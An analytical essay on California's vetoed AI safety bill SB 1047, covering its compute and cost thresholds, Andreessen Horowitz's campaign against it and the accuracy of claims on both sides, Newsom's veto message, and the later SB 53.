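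SB 1047 would have required anyone operating a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second to have written procedures for identifying large customers and asking about their plans. This threshold had neither a cost floor nor a yearly review. At the H100 speed Appenzeller used, it equals 25,000 chips, but if chip speed doubled every year, 25 chips would reach it after ten years and a single chip after about 15. His argument is stronger here than anywhere else in the bill, though the consequences would have been mild. The checks applied only when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, so a small cloud company would have had to write a policy but would almost never have used it.

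### Capable models below the threshold

Two years after the veto, the threshold's main weakness appears to be that it would cover too few models, rather than too many as Appenzeller feared. Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the company's Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, the count includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A commenter there noted that Anthropic's strongest models may still have exceeded that figure of 10^26.

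None of the models below 10^26 operations would have been covered under the final text of SB 1047. The spring version might have covered some of them, because it also applied to models that performed about as well as one above the threshold. That test was gone by the June hearing. Developers could then check before training whether a model would be covered, but the bill no longer applied to models that reached similar performance with less compute.

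Starting in 2027, the agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but models below the cost floor would still have been exempt. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 10^25 cost about $10 million, so a model trained with 10^25 operations would have stayed outside the law whatever threshold the agency set. The committee's staff foresaw this and said that the Legislature might have to change the floor. The floor would have protected Appenzeller's hobbyist and most of his startups, but it would also have exempted a dangerous model if a laboratory found a way to train it cheaply.

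Appenzeller argued that a model's size is a poor guide to its risk. For example, he said, a developer could train a fairly small model only on rocketry and get one that is quite good at it. He doubted that anyone could name a threat for which a large model would be more dangerous than a small specialised one.

Anthropic drew a different conclusion from the same weakness. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises a statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish. Since June 2026, Anthropic has wanted regulators to lower the threshold to 10^25 operations. McCandlish also wants them to consider what a model can do and how far AI is speeding up research. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company thinks it trains models more efficiently than they do.

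### "No clear threat model"

When Perault asked how well such thresholds track safety, Appenzeller first objected that people who talk about AI safety have "no clear threat model", meaning no agreed account of who might do what harm and how. That reasonably describes the public debate but is less fair to SB 1047, which listed fairly specific critical harms, including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

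He dismissed the threat of an AI takeover because the models of late 2025 could work alone for "a couple of minutes or a couple of hours" on very simple tasks. He also dismissed the threat of AI helping with weapons, because models "can't really innovate". He said they play back what people have already put on the internet, and called them echoes of the past, an image from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

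Two mathematical results from 2026 have refuted the claim about innovation. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. Nobody could have found that proof with a search engine. By July, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, had also been found with an Anthropic model. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (July 2026) judged it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the counterexample.

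The limit of a few hours no longer holds either. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026) described how about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow after working on it for 88 hours.

Cryptography is closer than other mathematics to the harms in the bill, because it protects banks, power companies and governments. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that, while testing unreleased models, each company found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that secures the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, and they are withholding the methods. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026).

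If Appenzeller had been right about innovation, SB 1047's exclusion for publicly available information would have covered nearly everything a model could output about weapons or hacking. It would not cover a new way to break encryption, so "I could find it with a Google search" no longer works as a general answer. This doesn't prove that a model can guide somebody through making a biological weapon, which takes laboratory skill as well as knowledge.

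### Regulating use, and the revenue test

Appenzeller would rather regulate what people do with a model than how developers build it. He compares models to databases and web servers, which anyone may develop freely, although the law restricts what people do with them. He said that everybody understands how a finished product should behave, but that rules for researchers "staring at very large matrix multiplication" are much harder to write. Perault added that a law on harmful use needs no exemption for startups, since small companies should obey it too.

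SB 1047 was closer to this than it sounds. The bill required a developer to have security measures and a safety protocol before training a model, but its strictest rule applied later. That rule barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or using it for anything beyond training, testing and legal compliance.

The main disagreement is about the period before a model becomes a product. A law that regulated only use would place no special duty on a company to test a dangerous model on its servers or protect it from theft. The cryptographic weaknesses pose a problem for this approach because the models that found them were not yet on sale.

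Appenzeller argued that if lawmakers insisted on a size test, it should measure revenue. He argued that a company with half a billion dollars in sales usually already has lawyers and accountants, so a new law would be "a speed bump" rather than fatal. Revenue is also far easier to establish than the number of operations used to train a model. He admitted that inflation would erode a revenue limit, but much more slowly than faster chips erode a compute limit.

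The level of a threshold matters as much as the principle behind it. In their May 2025 article, Appenzeller and Perault mentioned, among other possible models, a Texas proposal with a $100 billion revenue limit, which would have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. They rejected a Colorado limit of $5 million because it would cover many startups.

SB 53, which California adopted in September 2025, included the revenue test Appenzeller had wanted, with the threshold set at $500 million. Lawmakers raised it from $100 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to *SB 53*, a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But they also kept a compute threshold and excluded models below it. The law still regulates how companies build models, and its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development and storage as well as its use, as the text in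 ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows.

Testing both computing power and revenue makes sense, because computing power is a rough and increasingly unreliable sign of what a model can do, while revenue is a sign of what its developer can afford. A startup with no customers and a model that cost $150 million to train would have had every duty under SB 1047, but it falls below SB 53's revenue threshold for large developers. Appenzeller wants this result, and it is sensible if the model is harmless, but otherwise the state has put the fewest requirements on the company with the fewest people to spare for safety.

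Revenue doesn't always separate big companies from small ones either. Appenzeller knew of a company that was on pace for $500 million in annual sales after about 15 months on the market, with only tens of employees. Perault complained that SB 53 would put the company in the same category as Google. He conceded that lawmakers might reply that this was intended, and that a company with $500 million in sales can make one of those employees a general counsel.

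## Andreessen Horowitz's campaign and the veto, June to September 2024

Appenzeller's firm campaigned harder against SB 1047 than perhaps anyone else, but he had little to do with the campaign. Anjney Midha, a general partner, argued against the bill to startup founders. Martin Casado, another general partner, argued against it in public all summer, and the chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, replied to Wiener. Appenzeller's name isn't on the firm's podcast, its published interview or its letter to Wiener. His post on the day of the veto shows that he agreed with his colleagues, but their claims shouldn't be attributed to him.

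### Podcast, open letter and lobbying

The campaign started late. In *California's Senate Bill 1047*, a podcast episode released on 6 June, Midha and Harris (2024) said the bill had attracted little attention until the Senate passed it. They asked listeners to read it and spread the word. In an edited version released on 19 June, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) asked readers to call their Assembly member and post on Twitter, where he said many legislators pay attention.

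Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer" and laws aimed at people who misuse models. Appenzeller took much the same view in 2025, but Midha was blunter and called the safety concerns behind the bill largely science fiction.

The firm published an open letter in late June. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) quotes its warning that the bill would stifle open-source AI and discourage investment and small businesses. Wiener also complained of "a website" when he listed statements by a16z and the startup incubator Y Combinator, but he didn't name the site or say which of the two ran it.

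According to *Lies and deception* (2024), by Garrison Lovely and a co-author, the firm also hired one of Governor Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist and encouraged senior politicians to criticise the bill. Any figure for spending against SB 1047 alone is likely to be a guess, because official filings are a poor guide to spending on individual bills. LAist reported that Google's filing for the third quarter of 2024, for example, mentioned more than 30 bills without breaking down its spending.

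Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that it managed funds with stakes in nearly 100 AI development companies, including developers of open models. It offered these investments as a sign of expertise, which they are, but they also gave the firm a financial interest in the bill, since it stood to lose money if the bill hurt those companies. Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, reported that Casado acknowledged the problem in December, saying that a venture capitalist clearly has a bias and should not drive the conversation, but that "in that case I was actually driving the conversation".

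### Wiener's letter and the firm's reply

On 1 July, Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, accused the two firms of spreading false claims. He named three: that developers would go to prison for failing to anticipate harms, that the bill would effectively ban open releases, and that companies would leave California because the bill covered only developers located there. The prison claim came from Y Combinator. Wiener criticized a16z more mildly on that subject, for mentioning "criminal liability" without explaining that this applied only to people who intentionally lied to the government. He also said he was still waiting for a detailed proposal from either firm.

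Ramaswamy replied on 2 August. His letter, Andreessen Horowitz's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), rejects the suggestion that the firm was fearmongering and argues its case under seven headings:

- **Startups.** The thresholds are arbitrary and will soon catch many small companies.
- **Criminal penalties.** Officers would have to swear to uncertain judgments about risk, and their lawyers would tell them to list every danger imaginable, which would make the lists useless.
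- **Civil liability.** The bill adds penalties and court orders that go well beyond existing law.
- **California's economy.** Technology companies were already moving to states such as Texas and North Carolina.
- **Vagueness.** The definition of AI relies on undefined words such as "outputs" and "environments".
- **The "kill switch".** Hackers could exploit a built-in means of shutting a model down.
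- **Open models.** The bill has no specific protections for them, and its advisory committee could only add to their burdens.

The last of these is much more modest than Midha's June prediction that legal risk would "completely" crush open-source AI research in the United States.

On civil liability, the letter relies on a rule that a contract between developer and user often prevents negligence claims over purely financial losses. That rule has little to do with the harms the bill covers, since most victims of a biological weapon or an attack on the power grid would have no contract with the company that trained the model. But the firm was right that the Attorney General would gain new powers, and Wiener had been too quick to suggest that developers faced no significant new risk.

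The letter also argued that the bill was unconstitutional, because a state may not burden trade between states far more than the local benefits justify. It put those benefits at "essentially nil", since federal law already bans biological weapons and large cyberattacks. But those laws punish attackers, so SB 1047's requirement that developers take precautions beforehand would have been a separate benefit. The letter also said that the bill would not reach developers outside California, so companies could escape it by moving. Wiener had said that it covered anyone doing business in the state, though he cited no clause. If the firm was right about the bill's reach, the bill would have burdened the rest of the country less, and the constitutional objection would be weaker.

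### Did the campaign mislead?

*Lies and deception* accuses a16z of "misleading claims and outright lies". Readers can compare several of the claims with the version of the bill that was current when the firm made them.

On 19 June, Midha said that the bill required developers to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes. This was false. Since 5 June, the bill had required only "reasonable assurance", and even the stricter May wording had not required certainty. The critics also made a small mistake when they wrote that the bill had only ever required reasonable assurance.

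The claim about criminal liability is partly true, because lying in a sworn certification would have been a crime. But Midha spoke of criminal liability "when downstream users do something bad", and said that no rational founder would risk jail. A developer would not have committed perjury because someone else misused its model. Ramaswamy concedes in the letter that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but then says that officers might face prosecution for leaving out some dire but unlikely consequence. That is hard to reconcile with the concession, because an officer who honestly misjudged a risk would not have been lying.

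Wiener said that the shutdown duty didn't apply to open models once they had left the developer's possession. Andreessen Horowitz replied that, in the July text, the limit to what a developer controlled applied to derivatives but not to covered models themselves. That may have been a real gap in the drafting, but it would have made little difference to open models, because the bill counted copies as derivatives and a developer doesn't control a copy on someone else's computer. The final text closed the gap.

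The letter's claims about startups are its weakest part. It warns that "at least three existing models" exceeded a threshold of 3×10^25 operations, and names Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, GPT-4. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and the letter applied it to the full training of models built from scratch. The threshold for those was 10^26, which Wiener had pointed out no publicly released model had reached, so the bill apparently covered no existing models. The letter also says that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, although under the July text the original developer remained responsible for lightly modified versions.

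The firm did find one real flaw, which was that the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. Wiener fixed this and dropped the penalty of perjury about two weeks after the letter. Other critics had also complained about perjury, so it is unclear from the timing who persuaded him.

Wiener's letter wasn't entirely accurate either. He wrote several times that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million, though he acknowledged elsewhere in the letter that extensive fine-tuning could also trigger the duties. He also wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe occurred, but even the bill's narrower final text allowed action over an imminent threat.

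The charge of misleading people is fair for the claims about the standard of proof, jail and the number of covered models. The texts can't show whether anybody at the firm lied, because that depends on what they believed. Neither a16z nor Casado responded when Lovely and the co-author asked for comment.

Some of these claims spread well beyond the firm. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune that the shutdown duty would "devastate" the open-source community. *Lies and deception* notes that she didn't mention a16z's investment in her company. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited Li when she came out against the bill, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi.

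### Who supported the bill

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio continued to support the bill over the summer. Hinton said California was a natural place to start because the technology had taken off there, and Bengio published an article supporting it on the day of the Assembly vote.

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said, according to Goldman, that regulation of this kind was premature and that the industry should first agree on its own policies for testing models as they became more powerful. By the time of the veto, Anthropic and Elon Musk "cautiously supported" the bill, while Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

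Midha had called the bill "blatant regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use it to shut out smaller ones. This was one of a16z's main arguments, but it fits poorly with the fact that three of the companies best placed to benefit opposed the bill. A law can hurt large companies and still hurt small ones more, as Appenzeller argued in 2025, but that argument is about the cost of compliance and doesn't depend on large companies using the law against small ones.

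Other critics had different reasons. A letter to Wiener published by House Science Committee Democrats in August said that the bill concentrated on hypothetical dangers and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener had already told Goldman that other California bills dealt with those, adding, "You can't do everything in one bill."

### The final votes

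The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August by 48 to 16, according to the official roll call, which FastDemocracy reproduces. Press reports differ on the count, partly because a same-day release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gave it as 49 to 15. The most likely explanation is that one member switched from yes to no after the announcement. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments on 29 August by 30 to 9, and the bill reached Newsom on 9 September.

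Newsom had given little sign of his view, and Wiener said in July that he would love to have the governor's feedback. On 17 September, while the bill awaited his decision, Newsom spoke publicly about its possible chilling effect on open source, which was the closest he came to Appenzeller's objection.

### The veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, says the key question is whether to regulate models by the cost and number of computations needed to develop them or by their actual risks, and he favours the latter. He thought that covering only the largest and most expensive models, as the bill did, could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous.

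He also objected that the bill ignored whether people deploy a system in a high-risk setting, let it make critical decisions or give it sensitive data. In his view, the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. This is a loose description. The bill's duties concerned a model's capacity for critical harm, and a developer would have tested the model for that rather than testing each use separately. But a company whose large model did only harmless work would still have needed a safety protocol and an annual audit.

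Newsom and Appenzeller both doubt that a model's size is a good guide to its danger, and both want the law to pay more attention to how models are used. Appenzeller's example of a small model trained only on rocketry would fit easily into the veto message.

Newsom and Appenzeller drew nearly opposite conclusions from the first point, though. The premise that small models can be as dangerous as large ones could support a law that covers more models, and Newsom's phrase about false security suggests he thought the bill left too much out. Appenzeller used the same premise to argue against any regulation of model development. Newsom also rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve". He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. Appenzeller, by contrast,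 complained in 2025 that people worried about AI safety had no clear account of the threat.

Newsom's veto message contains neither of the two objections in Appenzeller's veto-day post. It doesn't mention open source, which Newsom had talked about 12 days earlier, or claim that the bill would harm academic research. It doesn't mention startups either. Newsom does worry about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public, which could include all three.

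None of this is evidence that Appenzeller influenced the veto. His rocketry example dates from a year later, and business groups had made the same point to the Legislature in the spring before the veto. If anything, the veto message's call for rules based on evidence and on "demonstrable risks" is closer to the August letter from Congress than to anything a16z wrote. The message doesn't mention open source, but a governor may not state all his reasons, so open source could still have played a part.

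### Reactions to the veto

Appenzeller thanked Newsom in his post that day. In *California Gov. Newsom Vetoes Controversial Frontier AI Bill* (2024), the law firm Orrick also welcomed the veto as a good outcome for a young industry. Orrick added that Newsom had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days, on subjects such as election deepfakes and watermarks for AI-generated images.

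Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he said that Newsom's criticisms conflicted, since they faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He has a point, but both criticisms can be true of a law that imposes too much on harmless large models and nothing on dangerous small ones. Wiener also said he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to change the bill, a complaint that is harder to answer. In the same release, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's co-sponsors, blamed the influence of a "deep pocketed tech industry".

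The Legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The bill's 30 votes in the Senate met that threshold, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were short of the 54 needed. Orrick didn't expect lawmakers to attempt an override.

Newsom instead asked three experts to analyse the most advanced models and their risks, and to advise the Legislature. They were Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Fei-Fei Li.
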